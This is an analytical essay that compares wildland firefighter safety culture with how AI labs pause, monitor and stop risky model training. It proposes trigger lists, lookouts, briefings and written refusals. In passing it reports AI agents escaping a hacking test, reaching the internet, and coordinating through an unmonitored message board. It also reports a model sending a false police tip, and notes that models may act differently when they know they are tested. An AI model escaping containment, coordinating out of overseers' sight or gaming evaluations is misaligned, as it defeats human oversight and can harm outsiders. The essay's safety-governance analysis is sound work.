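These accounts come from a self-selected group, since people who are content with how a lab handles risk have little reason to publish a resignation letter. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. Some readers online wanted everyone who quits for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That's a reasonable request, but people who stay usually hold shares too, and they may also feel pressure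 from their employer about what they say.

The people who stayed and spoke publicly are mostly leaders. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down", as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

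So the company's chief scientist and a departing safety employee agree that the pace is a problem. Their agreement makes Robinson's account more believable, although leaders also have a commercial interest in slowing everybody at once. It is little evidence of what ordinary engineers feel able to do in their daily work, and no lab appears to have published anything like the Forest Service's anonymous Life First survey.

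### What the pauses stopped

Four decisions in the second half of 2026 show what stopping can mean:

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | To strengthen safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
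| Around 1 October | OpenAI's launch of Astra | The model had failed the company's safety tests |
| From 30 November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from text. Reinforcement learning, with its scored tasks, comes later.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached that level for hacking. This looks like a trigger point, because OpenAI had chosen the condition in advance and acted on preliminary evidence.

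The pause was also narrow. Smaller training runs and product work continued, while OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. The new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. It keeps using that computing power after a pause ends, so managers under pressure could be tempted to trim it.

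OpenAI restarted work more carefully after the break-in than on 7 July. It reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company later had its strongest models attack its new training environment, looking for ways out of the virtual computers, routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI looked for new information this time, though the September incident suggests that the first round of fixes was not enough.

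Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the six-week training delay in December 2026. Its median estimate was that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, probably in part because research continues at Anthropic and its rivals during the delay. If the forecast is roughly right, the delay is worthwhile mainly for what Anthropic gets done during it. Using the six weeks to close a security hole, for example, could matter a good deal even if the dangerous model arrives at almost the same time.

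Amodei also announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make later models more powerful. This gives staff some time to notice a problem before the model helps build its successor, but only if somebody is looking for one. The wait is short compared with the 72 days Anthropic took to find its false police tip.

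### Who can say stop?

*Stop authority* is the recognized right of a named person or role to halt work without first having to persuade others. Most of what labs have described does not meet this definition.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The advisers therefore have to persuade the people who answer for revenue and launch dates. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer together. That officer had a more direct say than OpenAI's advisers have, but still worked for the company.

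The 30-minute rule is the closest thing OpenAI has to stop authority, because the teams that respond to an alert don't have to convince an executive before they pause a run. However, only an automated alert triggers the rule, so a tester who thinks a model seems "slightly off" can't use it.

The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reports that OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, and that training jobs stop automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This is an improvement on searching for hundreds of separate runs. But on 27 June staff were slow to decide to stop the models, and a faster switch wouldn't have helped because they thought there was no need to use it.

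Reviews between stages may help more with that problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, an organized, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable.

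With a safety case, whoever wants the run to continue must explain why it is safe, so a worried colleague only has to find a weakness in the explanation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", which suggests it can't yet produce them. Safety cases can also become a formality, because the team that writes one usually wants the run to go ahead, and a reader with a deadline may miss a poor argument in a long document.

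Who reviews the case also matters. OpenAI has put Mia Glaese in charge of both research and safety. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, told WIRED that safety work should play an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Early involvement helps because changing a training plan is much easier than canceling a launch. But a leader responsible for both research and safety may find it harder to stop her own project. Fire agencies make the same trade-off with the incident commander, who is responsible for both putting out the fire and keeping the crew safe.

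### What protects someone who objects

An employee who can't stop a run can still report it. Under OpenAI's framework, staff may raise concerns about violations through an internal policy, and the company promises to investigate. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a way to report violations anonymously. Internal channels are fast and don't expose secrets, but they depend on the goodwill of the company that runs them.

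That goodwill was in doubt in 2024, when the public learned that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and told the journalist Kelsey Piper about the practice.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

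The protection has three important gaps. First, it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a strange transcript may not be covered. Second, a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars in damage, and an agent leaving notes on a package service would hardly have looked like such a risk in late May. Third, the law does not specifically protect someone who goes to a journalist or a nonprofit.

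An employee might do better to report a broken rule than a danger, since the act also protects reports of violations. That works only if a rule covers the activity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet the California law and the EU's AI Act, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. It isn't obvious whether that would include a research prototype in a hacking test.

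The EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover violations of the AI Act from August 2026. It protects people who report through official channels and, under certain conditions, people who go public. It offers less protection to staff in San Francisco. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would cover reports of AI security flaws as well as violations of the law, but it had not become law by the end of that year.

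### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work". It did not say what the information was or who received it. Early coverage included no statement from the researchers.

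OpenAI may have had good grounds. Details of how a model breaks out of a test could help an attacker, and a lab has to keep secrets to keep its models secure. But the researchers may have been trying to warn somebody about a danger, perhaps after getting no response inside the company. No public information rules out either possibility.

Joshua Achiam, who left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, took a position between the two. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked. But he thought that whether the dismissals were justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr.

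If the Journal's account is right, the researchers probably fell outside SB 53's specific protections because of whom they told. Reporting to the attorney general would have been safer. But that office is unlikely to know as much about AI as a specialist group does, so an employee who wants a technical second opinion has a difficult choice.

The dismissals could also affect people who weren't involved. After the Thirtymile charges, some firefighters said they would make themselves less available for fires, whatever the merits of the case. Other researchers at OpenAI now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sharing safety information, or something close to it. Without more detail, they can't tell what they are allowed to share, so the cautious response is to share less. OpenAI could reduce that effect by describing the type of information involved, even if it kept the contents secret.

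### Can anyone grade a lab's risk culture?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which calls for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, people who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys showing that employees feel comfortable raising concerns. These are better measures than a promise to take safety seriously, because an outsider could in principle check them. But the code offers them only as examples, and companies don't have to publish the survey results.

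Outside raters work mostly from public documents. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' risk management, including the tone leaders set and whether staff can speak up. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent overall and OpenAI 33 percent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C. The index also found that, of the companies assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

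These overall scores cover much more than culture, and all of them predate the incidents of 2026. A company can also raise its score by writing a better policy. That may be worth doing, since employees can point to a published policy, but a rater can learn little from it about how a manager reacts when someone does. Cordner had to spend three fire seasons with crews and managers to see that kind of behavior, and no outsider seems to have had comparable access to a frontier lab.

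## How far can lessons from firefighting be trusted in an AI lab?

Fire traps and kills far fewer wildland firefighters now than it did in the 1930s, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from safety culture. Even a practice that protects fire crews might not protect anyone from an AI lab's mistakes, because the two kinds of work differ in important ways.

### Deaths since 1926

The longest count of entrapment deaths comes from Cook (2013), in *Trends in Wildland Fire Entrapment Fatalities…Revisited*. Cook, who worked for the Forest Service, found 392 between 1926 and 2012. He split the years at the disasters that led to big changes:

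| Period | Deaths | Deaths per year | Some of what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–56 | 186 | 6.0 | First organized crews, smokejumpers and hotshots |
| 1957–66 | 44 | 4.4 | Ten orders, first watch-outs, fire behavior courses |
| 1967–79 | 59 | 4.5 | Checklist for building line downhill, portable weather kits |
| 1980–94 | 71 | 4.7 | Compulsory fire shelters and fire-resistant clothing, more radios |
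| 1995–2003 | 18 | 2.0 | LCES, human factors and leadership training |
| 2004–12 | 14 | 1.6 | Facilitated learning analyses, more freedom not to attack every large fire |

(Cook gives 6.2 a year for the first period, apparently because he divided by 30 years instead of 31.)

Cook's figures look more like two drops with a long flat stretch between them than the steady downward trend he sees. The death rate barely moved for almost 40 years after the agencies introduced the ten orders, then more than halved after South Canyon. Most of the new periods also begin just after a run of disasters, so some improvement was likely even if the agencies had changed nothing.

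The series ends a year before the Yarnell Hill fire. NWCG (2017) counted 23 entrapment deaths from 2013 to 2016, 19 of them on that fire. Adding all 23 to Cook's last period gives 37 deaths in 13 years, or 2.8 a year, a higher rate than in the period before.

Page, Freeborn and colleagues (2019), in *A review of US wildland firefighter entrapments*, looked for a trend across every year from 1926 to 2017 instead of choosing periods to compare. Deaths fell by about 6 percent a decade, but they varied so much from year to year that the fall could be chance. Fatal entrapments stayed at about two a year. The researchers also built a database that includes entrapments everyone survived, and it lists 285 entrapments from 1987 to 2017, about nine a year, with no obvious trend. Crews seem to get trapped about as often as before, though perhaps fewer people die each time.

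The trend in entrapment deaths depends on what you divide them by. From 1992 to 2015, entrapment killed about one firefighter for every 20,000 fires, and that rate hardly changed, while deaths per acre burned fell by about 9 percent a decade. Neither rate accounts for how many people worked on each fire or for how long.

Entrapment killed nobody in 2024 or 2025. *Numbers and Lessons Collected from 2025 Incident Reports* lists 12 deaths in 2025: six were medical, two people were shot, two fell, one was hit by a tree, and one died driving. Most of the 11 deaths in the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *2024 Incident Review Summary* were medical. The center's *2025 Incident Review Summary* shows that recorded entrapments fell from 14 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, but the area burned also fell, from nearly 9 million acres to 5 million (Utility Dive, 2026). In June 2026, fire overran the helicopter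 crew in Colorado and killed three of them.

Most wildland firefighters who die on the job die in other ways. These are the shares in NWCG's count:

| Cause of death | 1990–98 | 1999–2006 | 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 21% | 23% | 24% |
| Vehicle accidents | 18% | 27% | 20% |
| Aircraft accidents | 24% | 23% | 18% |
| Entrapments | 29% | 14% | 17% |
| Falling trees or rolling rocks | 4% | 4% | 7% |
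| Other medical causes | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Miscellaneous | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| **All deaths per year** | 15.2 | 21.6 | 17.0 |

The last column includes some deaths that earlier reports would have left out, such as heart attacks within a day of finishing work. Still, the ten orders and LCES mainly address entrapment, so most of these people would have died even if both had worked perfectly.

*The price of doing business* (Belval, Pietruszka and Viktora, 2025) reports 465 severe injuries among Forest Service employees and contractors from 2019 to 2023, counting those that killed someone or required emergency transport or a hospital stay. Fourteen were fatal, eight of them in aviation. The recorded rate was about six severe injuries per 100,000 days worked. At that rate, a 20-person crew working 100 days a year would have one about every eight years. The staff who keep the records think they capture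 only 30 to 80 percent of severe injuries, which would make the true rate higher.

### Why culture can't take all the credit

Shelters and fire-resistant clothing could also explain only part of the pattern Page and colleagues found. They help people survive an entrapment without making one less likely, which would fit the pattern, but the death rate did not fall in the period when this equipment became compulsory.

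Warnings improved too. Michelle Ryerson, who chaired the NWCG's safety working team, told High Country News that faster alert systems had reduced deaths from advancing flames. According to Page and colleagues, forecasting models now predict cold fronts fairly well but predict thunderstorm winds poorly more than an hour or two ahead. Better forecasts might therefore help with a cold front like the one at South Canyon, if somebody tells the crew, but less with a thunderstorm like the one at Yarnell Hill.

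Agencies also used more aircraft and stopped trying to surround every fire. Crews don't get trapped by fires they aren't sent to fight, so the second change could have saved lives even if crews behaved exactly as before. The return to full suppression in 2026 may test that explanation.

Changes in reporting make this harder to judge. Cook thinks many early deaths went unrecorded, which would make the real fall larger than the records show. In *An assessment of research needs related to wildland firefighter safety*, Jolly, Butler and colleagues (2019) found that agencies had probably missed many entrapments. If firefighters have become more willing to report close calls, a flat count could hide a real improvement.

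Perhaps the most impressive claim for a safety program comes from California. The U.S. Forest Service's *USFS Fire Suppression* reports that 87 of the agency's firefighters died in entrapments there in the 40 years before a program called Safety First, and only one in the 30 years after it began. Such a large drop is hard to dismiss as chance, but shelters and better clothing arrived in the same years. The count also stops in 2003, three years before the Esperanza fire killed five members of a Forest Service engine crew in southern California.

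A smaller success, a drop in deaths linked to the agencies' fitness test, had little to do with culture. Eleven firefighters died of heart attacks while taking or preparing for the test between 1999 and 2006, but only three died during or after it in the next ten years. NWCG suggests that medical screening may have helped.

### What the studies of fire crews measured

In 2000, federal agencies began a large training program in human factors, meaning how stress, leadership and communication affect decisions. Firefighters must now take an introductory course before working on the fireline. Loveless and Hernandez (2015), in *Measuring the Wildland Firefighting Safety Culture Change*, compared entrapments from 1994 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013. They divided entrapments by the estimated days people spent on the fireline, and adjusted for the number of fires and the acres burned. The rate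 fell by 72 percent on federal fires and 46 percent on others.

This may be the best evidence that the reforms worked, but it has weaknesses. The earlier period starts with 1994, the terrible year that prompted the reforms, so some drop was likely. That can't explain the whole drop, because the median for federal summers also fell, from 21.5 entrapments to 8.5. The figures also seem to count people, not incidents. They average about 40 per federal summer before 2000, while Page and colleagues found about nine incidents a year in the whole country. If so, one fire that trapped 40 people would count the same as 40 separate failures that each trapped one.

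Nobody records how long firefighters spend on the fireline. Loveless and Hernandez estimated it from a sample of national situation reports, assuming 20 people in a crew and five on an engine. The result for non-federal fires depends heavily on this estimate. In spring and summer, average entrapments on those fires rose after 2000, but the entrapment rate fell because estimated exposure rose much faster.

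Page and colleagues found no trend in their data. They suggest that the two studies may disagree because Loveless and Hernandez used only one entrapment database and biased figures for fires and acreage. Loveless and Hernandez say that they found an association, not a cause, and mention that local forecasting, turn-downs and tactics were also improving.

Most earlier studies relied on surveys and interviews. According to Loveless and Hernandez, these largely found that people thought the safety culture had improved, with some differences between agencies and between junior and senior staff. Few studies measured injuries. Saveland and Pupulidy did, and found higher injury rates in the Forest Service in 2007 than in 1998, though comparing two years can't show much. Loveless and Hernandez cite no study that compared crews using Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles with similar crews that didn't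 use them.

The evidence is too weak to show that adopting firefighting practices would reduce accidents in an AI lab. It may be strong enough to justify borrowing a practice, such as posting a lookout, that takes few resources and makes sense for other reasons. Whether those reasons also apply in a lab depends on how the two kinds of work differ. The comparisons below are inferences except where a source is named.

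### Who gets hurt and who gets paid

A squad leader who ignores thickening smoke may die with her crew, but a researcher who ignores a strange evaluation result will probably be unharmed, and any harm may fall on strangers. This difference is serious because fear helps make firefighters careful. The smokejumpers who had their parachutes moved on the morning of the South Canyon fire didn't need a policy to make them care. Turn-downs also rest on the idea that people may refuse to risk their own lives, whereas a lab employee who objects is usually asking the company to give something up for other people's sake.

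But personal danger is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It didn't stop the South Canyon crew from going back to work twice. Many of the people who pressure crews are far from the fire, such as the governor who demanded retardant on steep ground. Lab executives are in much the same position. Firefighters' mistakes can also hurt outsiders, as they did near Las Dispensas in 2022.

A lab also creates its own hazard and expects to earn money from it. Fire crews respond to fires they didn't start, such as those caused by lightning, and leaving a fire alone can get people killed. A lab usually has no such emergency, so it needs a better reason for taking a risk.

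*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, uses Boeing as an example of how business pressure can affect safety work. Boeing told regulators that a new system in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

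The closest thing in firefighting to a training run is a prescribed burn, which an agency also chooses to start. A burn boss can wait for better weather, as a lab can delay a run, but at the Las Dispensas burn the staff were behind schedule and wanted to catch up. Firefighters can also gain from danger, since hazard pay adds 25 percent to their wages, but that is tiny compared with what a lab can lose by delaying a model. A practice that relies on people being willing to stop will therefore probably need more protection in a lab than on a fire.

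### What a lookout can see

Fire gives off smoke and heat, and a crew often knows within hours whether its fireline has held. AI labs can take much longer to discover a failure. Anthropic took 72 days to find a false tip its model had sent to the police, and an error in a model's training might not show up until after release. Such delays make it harder for lab staff to develop the kind of judgment experienced firefighters have.

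Crews can also learn the wrong lesson from a fire. Entrapments are so rare that a crew can skip the lookout for years without being trapped. *A Classification of US Wildland Firefighter Entrapments* (Page, Freeborn and colleagues, 2019) found that fire can trap people even when conditions aren't extreme or unusual, so a crew can't count on an obvious warning.

One advantage labs have here is that their computers can record nearly everything a model does. Labs are less good at recording people's decisions. Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools automatically keep a history of code changes, while developers write down their reasons haphazardly, if at all. OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, trace the agents' actions in detail but give few reasons for staff decisions.

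An AI agent can take many actions before a person has read the first alert, and a wildfire can also move too fast for people to react. At Yarnell Hill, the fire ran at 270 to 320 meters a minute, or about 10 to 12 miles an hour, according to the review by Page and colleagues. Fire crews prepare for this by choosing escape routes and trigger points before they start work. The speed of AI agents is a reason for labs to copy trigger points, but also to doubt practices that need a conversation, such as pausing to ask whether the situation has changed. If an agent can do serious damage in minutes, the trigger has to stop it automatically.

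The hardest difference to get around, which Navaie raises, is that a model may behave well because it is being tested, while a fire burns the same way whether or not a lookout is watching. Adding more evaluators won't help much if the model can recognize them all. On this point, labs probably have more to learn from fraud investigators, who expect people to hide things, than from firefighters.

Even so, concealment was not the main problem in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents used their second message board openly, and nobody was monitoring it. Ordinary lookouts would have helped there, even if they can't catch a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

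### Rivals and secrets

Fire agencies lend each other crews and share reports. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center collected information on more than 130 incidents from various organizations in 2025. A fire agency gains nothing when another agency's crew gets into trouble. But labs compete for customers and researchers, and a detailed account of how a model escaped from a test could help a rival or an attacker.

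Competition makes it harder to share information about safety problems, but doesn't rule it out if the law protects the people who report them. Airlines compete too, and aviation has a system that protects such people. Kroll and colleagues think labs need something similar, because companies tend not to keep voluntary promises that conflict with their incentives. They also cite Keller and Aplin, who argue that democratic governments should decide how far trade-secret law extends, so that people can disclose specific facts about how AI systems behave.

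Openness also doesn't guarantee useful information. Five overlapping systems track the deaths of US wildland firefighters, according to Page and colleagues. Of more than 200 entrapment reports, only about 75 had enough detail about the site and conditions to help researchers study why people survived. A shared database of AI incidents would have the same problem if each lab decided what to record.

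### Nuclear plants, airliners and fires

The nuclear and aviation models that Robinson recommended when he left OpenAI both assume that people understand the hazard fairly well.

Nuclear safety depends on engineers knowing enough about a reactor to work out beforehand most of the ways it could fail, and to put several barriers against each. Even there, people can lose track of what they have built. Kroll and colleagues recount that before the Chernobyl disaster, engineers made seemingly minor changes to the reactor's control rods and kept inadequate records of them. On the night of the accident, the plant had delayed a safety test for hours so that nearby factories could meet their quotas, and the late shift didn't recognize the danger this created.

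Aviation's safety methods depend on hazards repeating. Thousands of similar aircraft make similar flights, so investigators can learn from one failure and prevent the next, and engineers can estimate how often a part will break. These methods work less well when the problem is how the parts interact. Kroll and colleagues cite an argument that the crash of Air France flight 447, which many people blamed on the pilots, was caused mainly by the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certification covered.

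A fire crew knows how fire behaves in general, but not exactly what a particular fire will do that afternoon, so it expects its plan to go wrong and keeps a way out. A lab seems to be in a similar position while it trains and tests a new model. But the crew also assumes that a safety zone exists, and a lab may not have one if an agent reaches the internet or somebody steals a copy of the model.

Kroll and colleagues would object to treating AI as unusually mysterious, since they argue that large software systems have always surprised their makers. They say internet companies keep such systems running through site reliability engineering. Teams agree in advance on how much downtime a service may have, and delay new features if it goes over the limit. This rule is a useful precedent for stopping work without arguing about it each time. It is less reassuring about disasters, because a company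 notices an outage at once, loses money from it, and can survive a few.

The strongest argument for the nuclear and aviation models is that outside authorities have real power over both industries. A nuclear regulator can refuse a license, and an independent board can investigate a plane crash. This argument depends little on how well anyone understands the hazard. Fire agencies write most of their own rules and usually investigate their own deaths, which is one reason people argue over learning reviews. A lab could sensibly take its daily habits from fire crews, but firefighting is a poor guide to who should supervise the lab. Aviation may also be the better model for a product already on sale, because the product's failures repeat across many users.

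### "Culture is not an operating system"

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues warn that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed". (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of model performance.) They borrow the point from Silbey, who noticed that engineers often treat culture as something they can install. Kroll and colleagues see it as the norms and habits that make certain actions seem legitimate. A good culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but the pilot still has to act, and whether the decision stands depends on the organization having already decided to accept a small loss now to avoid a much larger one later.

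For example, a lab might appoint an official critic to every project. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the disagreement was not genuine or everyone knew it was a formality. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Several engineers warned that the space shuttle Challenger was unsafe to launch in the cold, but NASA launched it anyway.

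The fire record partly supports this warning. The Forest Service ran a series of safety programs from 2011 to 2017, and Cordner reports that these top-down programs got a mixed reception. But people can deliberately introduce some useful practices, such as posting a lookout or agreeing on a trigger point, without first changing the whole culture. Kroll and colleagues allow for this when they write that some team training can substantially improve safety.

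Their argument is limited because they draw mainly on famous disasters, and we hear much less about organizations that rushed, ignored bad news and had no accident. They acknowledge that little research has examined whether new governance practices, such as standard documents about models and data, make AI safer. They also reject discussions of danger "from AI", especially from systems that don't exist yet, so their paper offers little help with a model that tries to evade its monitors. The Hugging Face incident only partly fits their framework because it involved both a company's ordinary failures and a model's own tendencies.

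### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more basic objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

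Researchers who study high-reliability organizations are more hopeful. According to Kroll and colleagues, the two sides agree that accidents come from complexity but disagree about whether extra controls help. Kroll and colleagues follow the engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks controls can help if engineers derive them from a model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. She thinks the best solution is to redesign the system to remove the hazard.

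A fire crew's work is loosely coupled for most of the day, meaning the crew can stop, walk away and start again tomorrow. That gives a good culture time to have an effect, but the crew loses this slack when the fire suddenly intensifies.

OpenAI's test in July 2026 had the complex interactions that Perrow describes, since the agents' persistence, the unsolved tasks and the shared package service combined in a way nobody had planned. But the test was not tightly coupled, at least at first, because staff had seen signs of trouble and had time to stop it. Kroll and colleagues say that in many well-known disasters, too, people knew about the hazard beforehand and did not act on it.

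Perrow's objection will matter more if agents become much faster. If the Hugging Face break-in had taken five minutes instead of many hours, a culture of speaking up could not have stopped it once it began. A lab with agents that fast would have to give them fewer connections to each other and to the outside world, or decide not to run the test.

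## Which fire practices could an AI lab adopt?

Six practices from wildland fire look worth trying in an AI lab: trigger points, lookouts, briefings, turn-downs, learning reviews, and drills, including one called the staff ride. The designs below are untested proposals, and details such as time limits and numbers of people are guesses.

Several fire practices depend on a *duty officer*, someone on call at any hour who can halt any training run or evaluation without asking the people who want it. The duty officer should report to the board's safety committee, not to the head of research. The chief executive could overrule a halt, but only in writing and with a copy to the board. Covering every hour of the week takes at least five people, so a small lab might give the job to its security staff.

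### A list of triggers for each run

Before a run starts, the researcher who wants it and an engineer from the security team write a one-page list of conditions that will stop it. For a hacking test like ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026, the list might be:

- An agent reaches an internet address that isn't on the approved list.
- The monitoring system stops working.
- Agents leave messages for one another.
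- Someone finds an administrator account that no employee created.
- An alert comes in, and the on-call engineer can't show within 30 minutes that it is false.

Software should stop the run if an agent reaches the internet or the monitoring fails, because waiting for a person wastes time. Under the other conditions, the on-call engineer stops the run without needing permission. Only the duty officer can approve a restart, and must first write down what people have learned since the run stopped, so that the team doesn't go back to the same plan, as the South Canyon crew did.

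One list for the whole company wouldn't work as well, because runs differ. In May, OpenAI gave some of its training runs controlled internet access and meant to keep others offline. A company-wide alarm for internet access would have been useless for the runs that were supposed to have that access.

OpenAI already does much of this. Besides its 30-minute rule, it is setting reinforcement learning thresholds for when staff should contain a misbehaving model immediately, correct it during training, or leave the fix for the next run. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system for halting research models also stops their output if the system breaks down. But OpenAI hasn't described a list written for a specific run.

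The list would take two people an hour or two. Monitoring takes far more resources, but outsiders can't calculate the total because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

This practice is most likely to decay through copying. By the tenth list, people will probably reuse the previous one and change only the date, and after a few false alarms somebody will raise a threshold. The duty officer could reject any list without at least one condition specific to the run, and the lab could record who changed each threshold and why. People could still invent a token condition, but the record would show it.

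### A lookout who isn't digging

A lookout on a fire watches while the rest of the crew digs. In a lab, the lookout would come from another team, and her pay and promotion wouldn't depend on the run she was watching. She would follow one large run, or a few small ones, from start to finish. Each day she would read the alerts and a random sample of transcripts, and keep a log that anyone on call could search. If something bothered her, she would phone the duty officer and describe it, without having to prove it was dangerous. If the duty officer didn't answer within 15 minutes, she could pause the run herself.

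The log may be the most useful part. At OpenAI, it could have told the leaders handling the July crash about the message board.

Reading transcripts works best for finding common problems. If one transcript in 100 shows a problem, someone who reads 200 at random has about an 87 percent chance of encountering it. If only one in 10,000 shows it, the chance is about 2 percent. The reader also has to recognize the problem when she sees it.

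Software is better than people at finding rare problems. At OpenAI, detectors now check the model's internal activity at every step as it writes and flag anything worrying for slower, more thorough automated review. This system can cover far more than a person can read, but it may miss behavior that its designers didn't think of. The nearest thing to a human lookout at OpenAI may be its Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise.

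Posting a lookout takes a good researcher away from research. Managers may mind that more than the salary and give the job to whoever is least busy, which would make the lookout ineffective. A lookout who gets friendly with the team may also start to accept its explanations, so she should move on after a run or two. Security staff could occasionally slip a made-up transcript into her sample to see whether she reports it. OpenAI is adding automated tests of this kind for its monitoring software.

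### Briefings that name what would change the plan

On the day a run starts, its leader spends half an hour telling everyone involved what should happen and who can stop it. Then each person, starting with the most junior, names one thing that would make them want to stop the run. The leader also writes down at least one numerical prediction. Whoever takes over a shift checks the prediction against what has happened so far.

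At a briefing for ExploitGym, someone might have asked what a very persistent agent would do with a task it couldn't finish. The team could have predicted that most agents would give up on such a task within, say, two hours, and investigated when they didn't. OpenAI later found that agents could be more likely to join the message board when their task was harder or they reasoned for longer.

For a team of 12, the briefing uses six hours of working time. It will become a formality if the leader reads out slides and nobody's answer changes anything. Research papers have a similar weakness, because it is much easier to agree that something might go wrong than to specify what would count as a failure. Nearly all the papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their limitations, but when he scored eight papers on whether they listed their uncertainties systematically and estimated the remaining risk, the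 scores were close to zero.

Labs presumably hold meetings before big runs, but none seems to have published what people discuss in them.

### Refusals that follow the job

If a manager asked someone to start a run, approve a test result or switch off a safeguard, that person could decline in writing. They would describe the request, explain why they were declining, and suggest an alternative if they had one. The manager would have to reply the same day.

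Fire agencies rely on the supervisor to tell the next crew about a refusal. A lab could have the software it uses to assign work show the refusal, and require people to open it before they could accept the job. If a second person declined the same job, the software would send it to the duty officer and keep it on hold until she decided. The hold goes further than a turn-down on a fire, because a lab employee achieves little by stepping aside.

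A lab manager could also get around a refusal in a way fire agencies can't, by giving the job to an AI agent, which may do it without objecting. The rule would therefore have to cover agents too, and require a named person to read the refusal and take responsibility for the work.

Some refusals will be mistaken and cause delays. The bigger risk is that nobody refuses anything and managers take this as proof that the work is safe. A lab should expect some refusals every year, and someone outside the management chain should check what happens to the people who refuse. With only a few cases, one missed promotion proves little, but three would be worth asking about.

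Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a reporting channel that passes an employee's objection to the next person asked to do the work.

### Reviews and a shared library of close calls

After a trigger stops a run or an employee reports a close call, someone from another team would lead a short review. The people involved and their managers would explain what they saw and why their decisions made sense to them. The lab could not use what they say to discipline them, unless they lie. Other staff would handle suspected misconduct separately, using evidence they gathered themselves.

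The review should go further than the Forest Service's reviews do by naming the probable causes, saying roughly how sure the reviewers are, and giving each recommendation an owner and a date. A minor event might need one page and an afternoon, while a serious one could take several people a month.

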